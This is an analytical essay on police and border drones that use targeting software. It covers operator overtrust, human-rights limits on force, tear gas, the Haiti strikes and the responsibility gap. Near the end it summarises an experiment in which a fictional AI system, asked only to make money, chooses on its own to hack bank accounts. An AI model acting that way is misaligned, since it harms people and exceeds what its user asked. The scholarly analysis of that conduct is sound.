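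Holbrook and colleagues propose that operators be made to think for a set time before the advice appears, or see it only on request. Similar measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but none of these studies tested them on decisions to use force. Holbrook and colleagues' own results give some reason for doubt, because participants had already answered before the robot spoke, and most still reversed their answer when it contradicted them. Time to think helps most when operators can still look at what they are judging.

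### What happens to a hundred false cues

In the invented crowd of 5,000, the detector flagged about 100 people who had thrown nothing and 9.5 of the ten who had thrown something. The harm depends on how many of the false cues the operators accept. The table is based on the assumptions that they use force whenever they accept a cue and, generously, that they recognise every true cue.

| False cues accepted | People hit who threw nothing | Throwers hit | Share of those hit who were throwers |
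|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9.5 | 49% |
| 30% | 30 | 9.5 | 24% |
| 60% | 60 | 9.5 | 14% |

The rates are illustrative, but each has a rough counterpart in the experiments. The cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time when they could check it. Students in Dixon and colleagues' study agreed with 35% of false alarms from a gauge that was hard to read. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study, who could no longer see the evidence, deferred in 58% and 67% of disagreements. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the ordering is consistent with people deferring more as their own evidence gets worse.

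Even in the bottom row, a human check spares 40 people whom an autonomous weapon would have hit, but it is still a poor safeguard. With operators as careful as the cadets, about half the people hit would be innocent. Operators would have to reject 99 of the 100 false cues for nine in ten of the people hit to be throwers, and no group in these experiments came close to that. With tear gas, more innocent people would be hit, because each mistaken release also reaches people standing nearby.

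Better software would produce fewer false cues but might also make operators less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If an upgrade cut false cues from 100 to 50 but operators accepted 60% of them instead of 30%, the number of innocent people hit would stay at 30.

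None of these experiments put a serving police officer in charge of an armed drone over a crowd, and crowd-control drones may never have been tested in this way. The participants were mostly students, survey respondents and cadets, and the force was always simulated. Officers might do better, because they know what a riot looks like and answer for injuries, or worse, because a commander is waiting and colleagues are under attack. An agency could test this safely by inserting known false cues into training footage and counting how many its operators accept. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to scans of bags.

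## When force from a drone is lawful

Police have to justify force against each person they use it on, so an operator who rejects nine wrong target cues in ten may still break the law by acting on the tenth. But the law commonly excuses an officer who honestly and for good reason believed that someone was about to attack, even if the belief turns out to be false. Whether it excuses an operator who fires at the wrong person therefore depends largely on whether a target cue counts as a good reason.

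Most of the rules come from two UN texts, the *Code of Conduct for Law Enforcement Officials*, which the General Assembly adopted in 1979, and the *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms*, which a congress on crime prevention in Havana adopted in 1990. Neither is a treaty, but lawyers widely regard many of their key norms as binding, according to the Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*. The UN Human Rights Committee applies similar standards in General Comment 36 (2019), on the right to life, and General Comment 37, on peaceful assembly.

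Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights also binds European states, including Albania. Under Article 2, a death caused by force is lawful only if the force was "no more than absolutely necessary" for one of three purposes: to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent an escape, or to quell a riot or insurrection. Police responding to a riot must therefore still show that the force they used was absolutely necessary.

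### What a cue leaves unproved

Suppose an operator has a drone that fires sponge rounds, and software has marked a man in a crowd as a stone-thrower. The screen shows a box and a label but no picture clear enough to check them. Enemark draws five tests for lawful force from the UN texts: legality, precaution, necessity, proportionality and accountability. The software's label alone does not satisfy any of them.

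Legality requires domestic law to authorise the force and that law to respect human rights. A legislature may have allowed less-lethal weapons on police drones, as North Dakota's did, or banned them. If the law does not authorise the force, neither what the operator sees on the screen nor the accuracy of the detector can make it lawful.

The duty of precaution begins before the drone takes off. Commanders must plan the operation to minimise the risk of death and injury, which includes training the officers, giving a clear warning where possible and having medical help ready. The Basic Principles also require governments to evaluate "non-lethal" weapons carefully, to limit the danger to uninvolved people. An agency has not met this requirement if it has never measured how often its software mislabels people from 60 metres up, or if it sends its operators labels without video. The Basic Principles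 let an officer skip the warning before using a firearm if giving it would put officers at undue risk, but a remote operator can hardly claim to be at such risk themselves.

Necessity has three parts, which Enemark takes from Heyns. Force is necessary in kind if nothing milder would achieve a legitimate aim, in amount if it goes no further than that aim requires, and in time if the threat is immediate, a matter of "seconds, not hours". The label "stone-thrower" is least useful for judging whether a threat is immediate, because it describes something the man has already done. If he threw a stone a minute ago and is now walking away, firing a sponge round at his back is punishment, which police have no power to impose. So even a correct cue may not justify force. The operator needs to know what the man is about to do, which requires seeing him now.

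Proportionality compares the harm the police expect to cause with the threat they face. It is a separate limit because force can be the only way to achieve an aim and still be excessive. A sponge round might be the only way for a drone to stop someone painting slogans on a ministry wall, but the possible loss of an eye is far more serious than the graffiti. Likewise, police may not shoot a fleeing thief who endangers nobody. Harm to bystanders also counts, so the law generally lets police use expanding bullets, which are less likely to pass through a suspect and hit someone else. An operator who can see only the person the drone has locked onto, and not the surroundings, cannot make this comparison.

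Accountability requires the state to investigate properly when police cause death or serious injury. If police used a drone, investigators would need to know what the operator saw and what the software flagged. The *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026), by BINUH, the UN office in Haiti, adds non-discrimination to these requirements. A detector that wrongly flags members of one ethnic group more often than others in a crowd could lead even an unprejudiced operator to break that rule.

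### Running, crossing and wearing a mask

Running, crossing a line and covering one's face prove very little in law about whether someone is a threat, though they are tempting to use as signs of one because software can detect them fairly easily. Human Rights Watch explains that people may cover their faces at a protest to express a view or protect their privacy, and may carry helmets, gas masks or even mock weapons as part of their message. Under General Comment 37, an assembly can involve "pushing and shoving" without being violent.

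A mask may still be weak evidence that someone is throwing stones. Suppose that 300 people in the invented crowd of 5,000 are masked, including eight of the ten stone-throwers. A masked person is then about 13 times as likely to be a thrower as a person picked at random, which may justify a closer look with the camera. But 292 of the 300 have thrown nothing, so an operator who used force on masked people would hit about 37 non-throwers for every thrower.

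Running is worse evidence because police cause much of it. Once tear gas lands, nearly everyone runs, including parents looking for their children. If software treats running as suspicious, the first canister will produce hundreds of new cues, which an operator may take as confirmation that the crowd was dangerous.

Crossing a border without permission may be an offence, but it is not an attack, and the Basic Principles do not list it as a ground for using firearms. The grounds they list are defence against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, preventing a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, and arresting or stopping the escape of someone who presents such a danger. If someone crosses and then aims a rifle at a guard, the threat comes from the rifle, not the crossing. The 1951 Refugee Convention also forbids states to penalise refugees for unlawful entry when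 the refugees come directly from danger, report promptly and show good cause.

Guards may still make a lawful arrest, and may use some force if the person resists. A drone cannot take hold of someone's arm as an officer can, so its mildest physical force may be a Taser or a sponge round. The lack of a gentler option does not make that weapon necessary if a patrol could reach the person ten minutes later. At a border, the best lawful use of a targeting aid's cue is usually to send a patrol.

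### When police may break up a crowd

Police may disperse an assembly only in exceptional cases, and Human Rights Watch describes two. The first is when the crowd has turned violent, or police have clear evidence that serious violence is about to break out and that milder measures could not deal with it. The second is when police have no suitable alternative and the assembly is peaceful but unlawful, for instance because it incites violence, blocks access to essential services or causes "serious and sustained" interference with traffic or the economy, which closing a road for an afternoon would rarely do.

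A few violent people do not make a whole assembly violent. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has held that authorities "must spare no effort" to tell violent people from peaceful ones, and General Comment 37 adds that violence against a protest does not deprive it of its peaceful character. A map of cues can easily mislead a commander about how many people are violent. In the invented crowd, the detector produced about 109 flags for ten throwers. A commander who saw 109 red dots across a square would probably conclude that a riot had begun and might order everyone out, even though most of the dots were software errors.

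Even when police have grounds to disperse an assembly, separate rules limit the force they may use. Under the Basic Principles, officers must avoid force against an unlawful but peaceful assembly or, where they cannot, keep it to the minimum. They may never use firearms to disperse a peaceful crowd. In a violent crowd, they may use firearms only against people who pose the kinds of danger listed above, and General Comment 37 prohibits firing indiscriminately or in automatic mode. Pepper-ball guns are not normally classed as firearms, but the Skunk fires 80 balls a second, which raises the same concern about indiscriminate or automatic fire.

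General Comment 37 names targeted arrests as a milder alternative to dispersal. Targeting software could reduce the use of force here. If an operator can follow a man who threw a petrol bomb and guide officers to him, the police may not need to clear the square, and the officers can check that they have the right man before they do anything irreversible. If the same software is used on a drone loaded with gas, the operator can locate the man precisely but cannot confine the gas to that location.

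### Tear gas from above

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a riot control agent as a chemical that quickly irritates the senses or disables people, with effects that disappear shortly after exposure ends. The treaty's law-enforcement exception expressly covers "domestic riot control". It has no special rule for drones, and it limits the types and quantities of chemicals without giving a number. According to Enemark, the French company Aero Surveillance presented a drone launcher in 2015 that could reportedly carry up to 18 tear-gas grenades. Whether 18 grenades would be a lawful quantity to drop on one square depends on the size of the square, the wind and the ways out.

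Human rights standards are more specific. General Comment 37 treats tear gas as a weapon with wide and often indiscriminate effects. Police should use it only as a last resort, after warning people verbally and giving them a real chance to leave, and never in a confined space. The UN's 2020 guidance on less-lethal weapons adds that states should authorise remote-control weapons only if they can ensure that the intended or ordinary use would comply with human rights law. Enemark objects that the guidance does not explain how a drone could meet that condition. The condition largely restates the law, but it does require the agency to show compliance before it buys the weapon.

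The legal case for Amnesty International's objection to the drone drops in Haryana depends mainly on who breathes the gas. Police in Lucknow and Chandigarh have answered such worries by claiming that drones are more accurate. A drone may well put a canister closer to the chosen spot than an officer can by throwing it, but that does not make the cloud any smaller. If the gas spreads to a radius of 10 metres in a crowd with two people per square metre, it reaches about 630 people, whether the canister landed two metres from the intended spot or ten.

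Better placement has some value, because an operator can keep gas away from a hospital entrance or drop it so that people can escape in the other direction. A vertical drop also avoids one of the worst injuries from tear gas, which occurs when an officer fires a canister straight at someone's head. But falling canisters are dangerous too. Without air resistance, one released from 30 metres would land at about 87 kilometres an hour.

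Drones also let police gas people deeper in a crowd. Officers who throw shells by hand mostly reach the front, near the barricades, where the people attacking them are likely to be. A drone can reach the middle, where most people are peaceful and everyone is furthest from clean air. Enemark warns that gas delivered by any means can cause panic and a stampede, and the middle of a dense crowd is the worst place for one to start. Any claim of accuracy should therefore come with a record of where the canisters landed, how many people were there and which exits they had.

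### Enemark's argument about distance

Enemark's article, in the journal *Criminal Justice Ethics*, is the fullest treatment of whether police could use armed drones ethically. Enemark does not reject them outright. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Officers who feel safe use less force.
2. An officer who works through a drone is physically safe, and so has no need to act in self-defence and more time to see what a suspect is doing.
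3. That officer also perceives less, because a camera conveys demeanour and surroundings poorly.
4. The officer has fewer mild options, because a drone cannot push someone back, handcuff them or accept a surrender.
5. People may cooperate less with police they cannot see or reach, and a crowd may grow angrier.
6. Armed drones may therefore be justified in some emergencies, but a plan to use them against crowds is hard to reconcile with ethical policing.

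Enemark supports the link between safety and restraint with the example of Northern Ireland, where the use of force reportedly fell drastically after police received body-length shields and fireproof overalls. The example is useful but only partly fits drones. Those officers were still present, so they could see the crowd and talk to people in it, whereas a drone pilot is protected but loses that view and contact.

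Drone pilots most plausibly benefit from extra time when a suspect suddenly reaches into a pocket. An officer facing the suspect may shoot for fear of a gun, then learn that the object was a phone. A pilot is in no danger and can wait to see what the suspect pulls out. But the pilot may still feel pressure to fire quickly to protect others, and in a riot there is nearly always someone to protect, such as a colleague at the barricade.

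Better cameras could weaken the point about perception, but the lack of mild options would remain. Jay Stanley, whom Enemark cites, argues that officers at a distance are likely to misjudge when to use force and to use too much of it. The equipment could be part of the reason. If the situation calls for a hand on someone's shoulder and the drone carries only pepper balls, an officer who feels obliged to act will use them.

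Enemark's claim about cooperation has the least evidence. Enemark assumes that a crowd will find the force illegitimate and become more violent if it cannot fight back and sees no officers in need of protection. This is plausible, but neither Chandigarh nor Tirana is a test of it, because in both cases the violence began before the drones dropped gas and officers were present throughout.

The argument best fits an emergency in which a lone sniper is firing on a crowd from a tall building. The threat to life is severe and visible, no bystanders are near the sniper, and sending officers up the stairs might lead to more deaths. Hostage-takers and suspected suicide bombers are harder cases because an officer on the spot can negotiate, observe the person closely and accept a surrender at once, and because a drone's weapon might hit the people the police are trying to save. A strict reading of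 the US constitutional test, which asks how a reasonable officer "on the scene" would have acted, might also deny this defence to a remote officer. A protest has almost none of the features that make the sniper case easy.

### Whether a machine could judge necessity

Nobody has to settle whether software can apply these tests as long as a human applies them. But the arguments about autonomous weapons show what the human is supposed to contribute. Human Rights Watch argues that machines cannot judge necessity because they miss context, such as tone of voice and facial expression, and cannot relate to a suspect as a fellow human. Weighing harm against a threat requires qualitative as well as quantitative judgment. A machine also lacks the natural human inhibition against hurting others and cannot talk someone down.

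Paul Scharre and others point out that machines aim better than frightened officers and do not get angry. Human Rights Watch accepts that a machine would feel no fear or anger, but replies that it would also lack compassion. These arguments partly concern different steps in the use of force. Better aim reduces harm when the decision to shoot is correct, but makes hitting the wrong person more certain when it is not. Freedom from fear helps with the decision itself, but a human pilot in a quiet room already has much of that benefit, so it is a better argument for remote control than for autonomy.

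Human Rights Watch's argument is weaker when it predicts that software will probably never read human behaviour as well as people do. Programs can already describe a scene in sentences, and predictions about what machines will never do have often been wrong. General Comment 36 raises doubts about weapons that lack "human compassion and judgment" without making such a prediction. It recommends that states not develop or use these weapons unless they establish that the use conforms with the right to life.

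Having a human approve each shot answers only some of these objections. The operator brings judgment and an inhibition against hurting people, though distance may weaken that inhibition. The operator can understand the context only with a good picture, and preferably sound, and can hardly persuade people without hearing their answers. Human Rights Watch says that the software that suggests targets to armies processes sensor data much as an autonomous weapon would, and often cannot show why it picked someone. An operator who relies on the suggestion alone makes a decision with the same faults.

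An armed drone may also deter protest about as much with a human approving each shot as without one. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that the threat of automated violence alone could keep people off the streets. People looking up at a drone cannot tell whether it is armed, whether a human approves each shot or how much that human sees. Some will stay at home, and a rule requiring human approval will not reassure them unless they have reason to believe it is followed.

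### Borders under the law of war

A government may try to avoid the strict policing tests by claiming that its border is a battlefield. *Defending the Boundary* (Brehm, 2017) examines this claim for autonomous weapons systems, including those that guard a perimeter and keep people out. In armed conflict, soldiers may attack people for belonging to a category, such as the enemy's armed forces, whereas human rights law requires police to "individuate" force, meaning they need a reason that applies to the particular person. Software that sorts people into types is therefore much easier to reconcile with the law of war than with the rules for policing.

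According to Brehm, the law of war is never the only law that applies to such weapons, and it is often not the main one. An army in an armed conflict may also carry out police work, such as controlling a civilian crowd, and policing standards may then govern its use of force. Someone has to recognize which situation the army is in and when that changes. A detector that finds a human shape near a fence cannot do this, because shape alone does not distinguish a fighter from a farmer.

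Brehm concludes that outside combat, a human must be continuously, actively and personally engaged in every use of force. Humans must also stay involved enough in targeting to explain the reasoning behind an algorithm's decision in the particular case. These requirements demand more than having someone press a button. A pilot who glances at four video feeds in turn would have trouble meeting the first, and an operator who knows only that the severity is "high" could not meet the second. Even in combat, Brehm wants frequent human control over each attack and limits on its area and duration.

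At most borders the law of armed conflict does not apply, because there is no armed conflict. Armed conflict involves fighting between states or sustained violence with organised armed groups. People who cross a desert to look for work or asylum do not create one, even if politicians call it an invasion. The 2018 demonstrations at the Gaza fence were a harder case because Israel and Hamas were in an armed conflict, and Israel treated the demonstrations as part of it. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in 2019 that the demonstrations were civilian in nature despite some serious violence, and that policing standards governed the force used against them. On either view, a soldier still had to decide whether each person at the fence was fighting, and approaching the fence was not enough to establish that.

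A government cannot apply the rules of war to its rifles and the rules of policing to its tear gas when it uses both against the same people at the same moment. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare, so a government may not use it on a border crowd that it treats as an enemy force. If the government defends the gas as lawful riot control, it is doing police work and must meet the policing tests for its rifles too. This argument is weaker against Israel, which signed the convention but never ratified it.

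### The strikes in Haiti

Human Rights Watch knows of no place other than Haiti where security forces have repeatedly used explosive quadcopters for law enforcement. It counted at least 1,243 people killed in drone strikes there up to 21 January 2026 and another 738 injured. At least 49 of the injured were reportedly not members of criminal groups. Other counts are much lower. The advocacy website canada-haiti.ca, in *Most Victims of Haiti's Drone Strikes are Innocent Civilians*, counted about 400 deaths by adding up the 2025 quarterly reports from BINUH, the UN office in Haiti.

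Different dates explain part of the gap. Human Rights Watch says about 500 of the deaths it counted, over 40%, occurred between 1 December and 21 January. If they were evenly spread, about 200 occurred in January, after the year covered by the UN's figures. That still leaves a gap of more than 600 deaths, so any claim about how selective the strikes are depends heavily on whose figures one uses.

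BINUH publishes separate figures for people outside gangs whom the drones killed or injured. The last row comes from UN News's *Haiti: More than 1,000 killed between July and September* (2026).

| Period | Killed or injured by explosive drones, outside gangs |
|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | BINUH: 32 |
| January–March 2026 | BINUH: 69 (41 killed, 28 injured) |
| April–June 2026 | BINUH: 9 |
| July–September 2026 | UN News: 14 (4 killed, 10 injured), possibly including gang members |

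The fall after March could be due to better targeting, fewer strikes or poorer access for investigators. Deaths from security operations of all kinds also fell, from 1,149 in the first quarter to 514 in the third, according to the UN human rights office.

The first-quarter figures are the best argument for the drones. BINUH attributes 626 of the 1,149 deaths to ground operations, which leaves 523 for the drones. Of those, 41 (about 8%) were people outside gangs, compared with 25% of those killed in ground operations. If these numbers are right, the drones hit their intended targets more reliably than police did on the ground.

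The figures depend on who counts as a gang member, and canada-haiti.ca criticises BINUH for applying the label too readily. More importantly, police may not kill someone merely for belonging to a gang. The Basic Principles allow intentional lethal force only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Human Rights Watch examined seven videos of strikes on vehicles and people. Some of the people were armed, but none appeared to be committing violence or posing an imminent threat to life. In early 2026, a drone struck a gang leader's home in Canaan, north of the capital. A planned attack on a house fails the test of immediacy unless someone inside is about to kill.

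Marta Hurtado, a spokesperson for the UN human rights office, said that some or even most of the drone and helicopter operations "could be described as targeted killings", according to UNOG Newsroom's *Haiti UN Human Rights report on impact of the expanding reach*. The reason given was that the forces appeared to have identified particular people in advance and killed them deliberately. Choosing a target in advance and hitting only that target is good practice for a soldier, but it can be evidence of an unlawful killing by police because it suggests that they had time to consider other options.

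Some strikes could be lawful. Between 29 and 31 March 2026, more than a hundred armed men from the Gran Grif gang attacked 16 localities in the Artibonite region, killing 95 residents. They dragged some victims from their beds and shot them in front of their houses. If an operator had seen a gunman about to shoot a captive, with no police within reach and no residents within the blast radius, using an explosive drone would probably have met every test except perhaps legality, which depends on Haitian law. What the gunman was doing at that moment would have justified the strike, and that justification would have ended if he dropped the rifle.

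Gangs control whole neighbourhoods, and police who try to make an arrest there may be killed. That danger can justify heavier protection, more planning and, in a gunfight, more force. It does not remove the need for an imminent threat, and the Basic Principles expressly bar governments from using a public emergency to justify departing from them. Drones also endanger residents. On 11 March, one fell into a yard in the Martissant district and seriously injured two girls aged seven and nine, who were either sisters or playmates. One of them lost a foot.

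If Haiti claimed to be fighting an armed conflict, and the facts supported this, its forces could lawfully attack some gang members who posed no imminent threat. They would still have to spare civilians and call off attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm, so the September 2025 strike near the children's gift distribution would be very hard to defend under these rules as well as under those for policing. Amnesty International considers the strikes probable extrajudicial executions and has asked the authorities to clarify who operates the drones and under what legal framework.

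## Whether nominal control leaves an accountability gap

Police can break the rules on the use of force and still leave the injured person with nobody to hold to account. Heyns raised this concern about police drones in 2014, when he asked "who is responsible if things go wrong", as Common Dreams reported. Officials can reply that the operator is responsible for approving the force, but that is fair only if the operator could reasonably have done something else.

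In a hypothetical case, a police drone armed with sponge rounds hovers over a protest, and its software draws a red box around a man holding a phone and wrongly labels him "armed". The officer at the controls has four seconds to fire before the cue lapses. The officer fires, and the round blinds the man in one eye.

The officer, the engineers who trained the detector and the commander who sent up the drone all caused the injury, because it would not have happened if any one of them had not acted. A person can cause harm without being at fault, but someone morally responsible for harm deserves blame for it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, sets out the usual conditions for moral responsibility: the person knew the relevant facts, could decide freely and had other options. Being answerable means having to explain what one did and why, and an officer may owe a full explanation without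 deserving blame. Legal liability means that a court can punish someone or make them pay. A police agency may have to pay even if none of its employees deserves blame.

An official who says that a human made the decision has identified one cause of the injury, but not who deserves blame, who owes the injured man an explanation or who should pay him.

### The responsibility-gap argument

Matthias wrote about machines that go on learning while they are in use. Three years later, Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons systems in war. Put together, their argument runs:

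1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it.
2. The makers of a learning machine cannot predict or control everything it does.
3. The person who sends the machine out does not choose its particular acts either.
4. The machine itself cannot bear responsibility, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. So for some harms there is nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible.
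6. It is wrong to use a weapon if its nature typically leaves nobody responsible for the people it kills.
7. So it is wrong to use weapons of this kind.

Matthias illustrates how manufacturers lose control with the example of a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. The lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since the sale, so nobody at the company could have predicted the delay.

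Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but cannot be responsible for what they do. He argues that punishment must make the offender suffer, and that dismantling a machine would not do this. He bases his moral premise about weapons on respect. If nobody accepts responsibility for taking a life, he writes, we treat the enemy like vermin. He adds that bereaved relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

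Sparrow's main example is an aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendered soldiers for reasons of its own, not because of a targeting error. A police detector that mistakes a phone for a gun has no reasons of its own, and a human then acts on its error.

### The argument with an operator in it

For the man with the phone, the argument would have to run like this:

1. It is fair to hold the officer responsible only if the officer had enough control over the decision to shoot.
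2. The maker could not foresee that the software would mistake this man's phone for a gun.
3. The officer chose to fire, but had only the red box and four seconds to go on.
4. The software cannot bear responsibility.
5. So nobody is responsible for the man's injury.

The requirement of control and the claim that software cannot bear responsibility still apply. The biggest change is that a human now chooses the particular act. Sparrow thought that human approval would avoid the problem for some time, but he saw how it could return. He described a fighter pilot whose display marks other aircraft as friend or foe, and asked, without answering, whether the pilot is still responsible if the display is wrong. An officer who relies on a red box is in much the same position.

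The claim about the maker is also weaker here. If a detector stops learning before it goes on sale, people can estimate its error rate in advance, even if they cannot predict whom the next error will hurt. Matthias argues that such figures do not settle who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best does not guarantee that a particular lift will. For a weapon, the error rate matters more than he allows. Suppose a police force fires on 500 "armed" cues a year and 4% of them are wrong. Anyone who approves the programme knowing this has accepted that officers will shoot about 20 people a year by mistake.

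The conclusion does not follow, because the argument covers only the maker, the officer and the software. Somebody also set the four-second limit, decided what the officer would see on the screen, and bought the system with or without testing it. For nobody to be responsible, all these people must also have taken proper care, which can happen. Matthias gives the example of a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. But the distance to Mars makes that delay unavoidable, whereas a police agency can often choose how much time its operators get.

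Matthias also doubted that a human checker could close the gap. Discussing software that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available, he argued that nobody would need the machine if an expert could check every result. His objection applies less to targeting aids, which can narrow a large crowd to few enough people for an operator to check, but it still applies when the operator gets no time to check them.

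### Nobody, many people or the nearest operator

An inquiry into a shooting could find that nobody was at fault, or that so many people contributed that no one stands out as responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the second outcome the problem of many hands. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) retells one of her examples, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. So many programmers and executives had worked on the machine that it was hard to determine the responsibility of the key individuals.

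In the phone case, an annotator may have labelled dark phones as pistols, an engineer may have chosen a low threshold, a buyer may have skipped the field trials, and a commander may have set the time limit. Each can truthfully say that their part alone would not have hurt anyone. Even so, each person's blame need not be small, because blame does not have to be divided among them as compensation can be. If the commander and the officer both knew that the boxes were usually wrong, each may deserve as much blame as if they had acted alone.

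Elish is most concerned with a third outcome, in which the operator takes the blame for what others designed. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but the blamed operator of an automated system protects the technology's reputation.

Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, so the operators estimated it from the level in a tank, which misled them. The plant's managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error.

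In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a person, and the car's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped it in time, was disabled while the software ran. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber. The driver had been looking down before the crash and was partly at fault, but an operator who is partly at fault can still take far more of the blame than their control over the machine justifies.

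An approval button can be designed to make an operator responsible for an action without giving them real control over it. In 2015, Tesla proposed that its cars change lanes by themselves once the driver had approved the change by clicking the turn signal. A driver who checks the mirror first has some real control over the manoeuvre, while one who clicks out of habit only takes on responsibility for it.

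Elish expects crumple zones to form mainly after accidents that get immediate publicity. The Therac-25 overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one. By then, inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians escaped blame. If a drone injures a protester, video of it is likely to be public within the hour, long before anyone has examined the detector.

Police agencies may defend their officers more firmly than Uber defended its driver, in which case the software could take the blame instead. In *Moralities of Drone Violence*, Enemark (2023) discusses the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus's warning that "the drone did it" could replace the old excuse of following orders. Enemark also treats fair blame as one sign of meaningful human control, so if it would be unfair to blame the operator for a wrongful shot, the operator was not really in control. This test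 cannot settle hard cases, because one must judge the operator's control before knowing whether blame is fair. But it does mean that an agency that insists its operators are in control cannot also excuse every mistaken shot as a software error.

### Changing the four seconds

In the phone example, small changes to the facts shift the blame from one person to another. An officer with forty seconds could zoom in and see the phone, and would deserve most of the blame for firing without looking. An officer with one second could do little more than react to a colour, so the blame would shift to whoever set the time limit, if anyone did. If the man seemed to be raising a gun at somebody, the apparent danger left only a second to act, and the shot may have been an honest mistake. If a commander set the limit to get through more cues per hour, the commander took away the officer's chance to check.

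Suppose next that the officer was warned in training that the software often confuses phones with guns. The officer then had a specific reason to doubt the box and is more to blame for trusting it. Without that warning, more of the blame falls on anyone who knew about the problem and did not pass it on.

Makers usually disclose some limits. Under the traditional rule that Matthias describes, people who run a machine according to its manual accept responsibility for the results, and the maker is responsible only if the machine departs from the manual. A candle's owner is responsible if it burns down a house, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of people is working as specified if its manual gives that figure. A maker can therefore shift responsibility to the police by publishing the figure, and Sparrow agrees that those who deploy a weapon despite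 a disclosed limitation take on responsibility for it. But if the department that bought the drone doesn't pass the figure on to the officer operating it, the responsibility should stay with the department.

A warning to the man could also have prevented the injury. If an officer had time to order him over a loudspeaker to show his hands but fired without doing so, the officer is more to blame. But hardly anyone in a noisy crowd could hear, understand and obey such an order in four seconds.

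The known error rate determines what the officer had reason to believe. If 98 of every 100 "armed" boxes had been right, the officer had good grounds to trust this one. If only nine in 100 had been right, an officer who knew that and fired on the box alone would deserve heavy blame. If the agency knew but kept the figure from its officers, it would deserve that blame instead. An agency that never measured the rate cannot use ignorance as an excuse, because it chose to send out a weapon without doing so.

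Finally, blame depends on whether the officer was free to refuse. If officers could let cues lapse without consequences, the officer freely chose to fire. If the commander had already moved two colleagues off the unit for refusing too often, the commander shares the blame, but the officer still deserves some because the risk of a worse posting does not justify blinding someone.

The weapon's category can distort everyone's judgment of these points. Heyns warned in his 2014 report that police may rely on the label "less lethal" and fail to assess whether the force exceeds what the situation requires, as Common Dreams also reported. Because of that label, an officer who would never fire a bullet based on a red box may fire a sponge round, and the agency may test the software less carefully.

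### How people divide the blame

The public may not weigh these details. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked about 160 people in Britain and the United States to judge a fictional incident in which an AI system stole money by hacking bank accounts. In one version, the user told the AI to hack the accounts. In another, the user asked it only to make money, and the AI chose to hack the accounts. In the third, the AI chose both the goal and the method. Participants rated the user and the AI separately on scales from 0 to 100.

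| Who chose what | Blame: user | Blame: AI | Cause: user | Cause: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and method | 86.7 | 47.4 | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| User chose goal, AI chose method | 49.7 | 73.7 | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| AI chose goal and method | 49.4 | 73.2 | 48.0 | 78.1 |

People put most of the blame on whoever chose the harmful method, but they still gave the user nearly 50 points of blame when the AI chose everything.

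The officer in the phone case is at the other end of the chain, because the software picks out the man and the officer acts. Carro and Lagnado also tested this arrangement, with an AI giving the instruction and a human doing the hacking. Participants consistently saw the human as more of a cause than an AI in the same role. If that holds for police, people will tend to see the officer who fires as the main cause, as Elish's account would predict. In a further experiment, adding the AI's developer to the story lowered the causal ratings of the user but not of the AI. An inquiry that names the company behind the detector might therefore lead people to blame the officer less.

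These participants judged a bank theft knowing exactly what everyone had done, so the numbers may not carry over to a split-second decision at a protest. Other findings vary with the setting. Carro and Lagnado cite one study in which people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same farming decision. They also cite studies of self-driving cars in which people blamed the system more than the human. In another study they cite, people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable. So a maker that presents its software as a partner with its own judgment could draw blame away from the police who use it.

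There is less evidence about agencies. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, describes an earlier experiment based on publicised AI failures. When the story involved a moral violation, participants judged the AI's conduct to be more wrong, but not the conduct of the organisation, programmers or users behind it. In another experiment, people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more. Public anger alone may therefore put little pressure on a police agency that bought a bad detector.

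Operators may also misjudge how much blame they will face. An officer who feels less responsible when working with an AI, as the cadets playing drone operators did, may still be the only person blamed.

### Objections to the gap

Many people would say there is no gap, because commanders are responsible for choosing to deploy an unreliable system. Sparrow considered this view and compared such a commander to an officer who orders an artillery bombardment, accepting the risk that some shells will land wide. He replied that the comparison becomes unfair as a weapon makes more of its own choices. That reply has little force against a detector that only labels people, because the equipment's error rate can be measured. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument even for autonomous weapons, arguing that it rests on incoherent assumptions.

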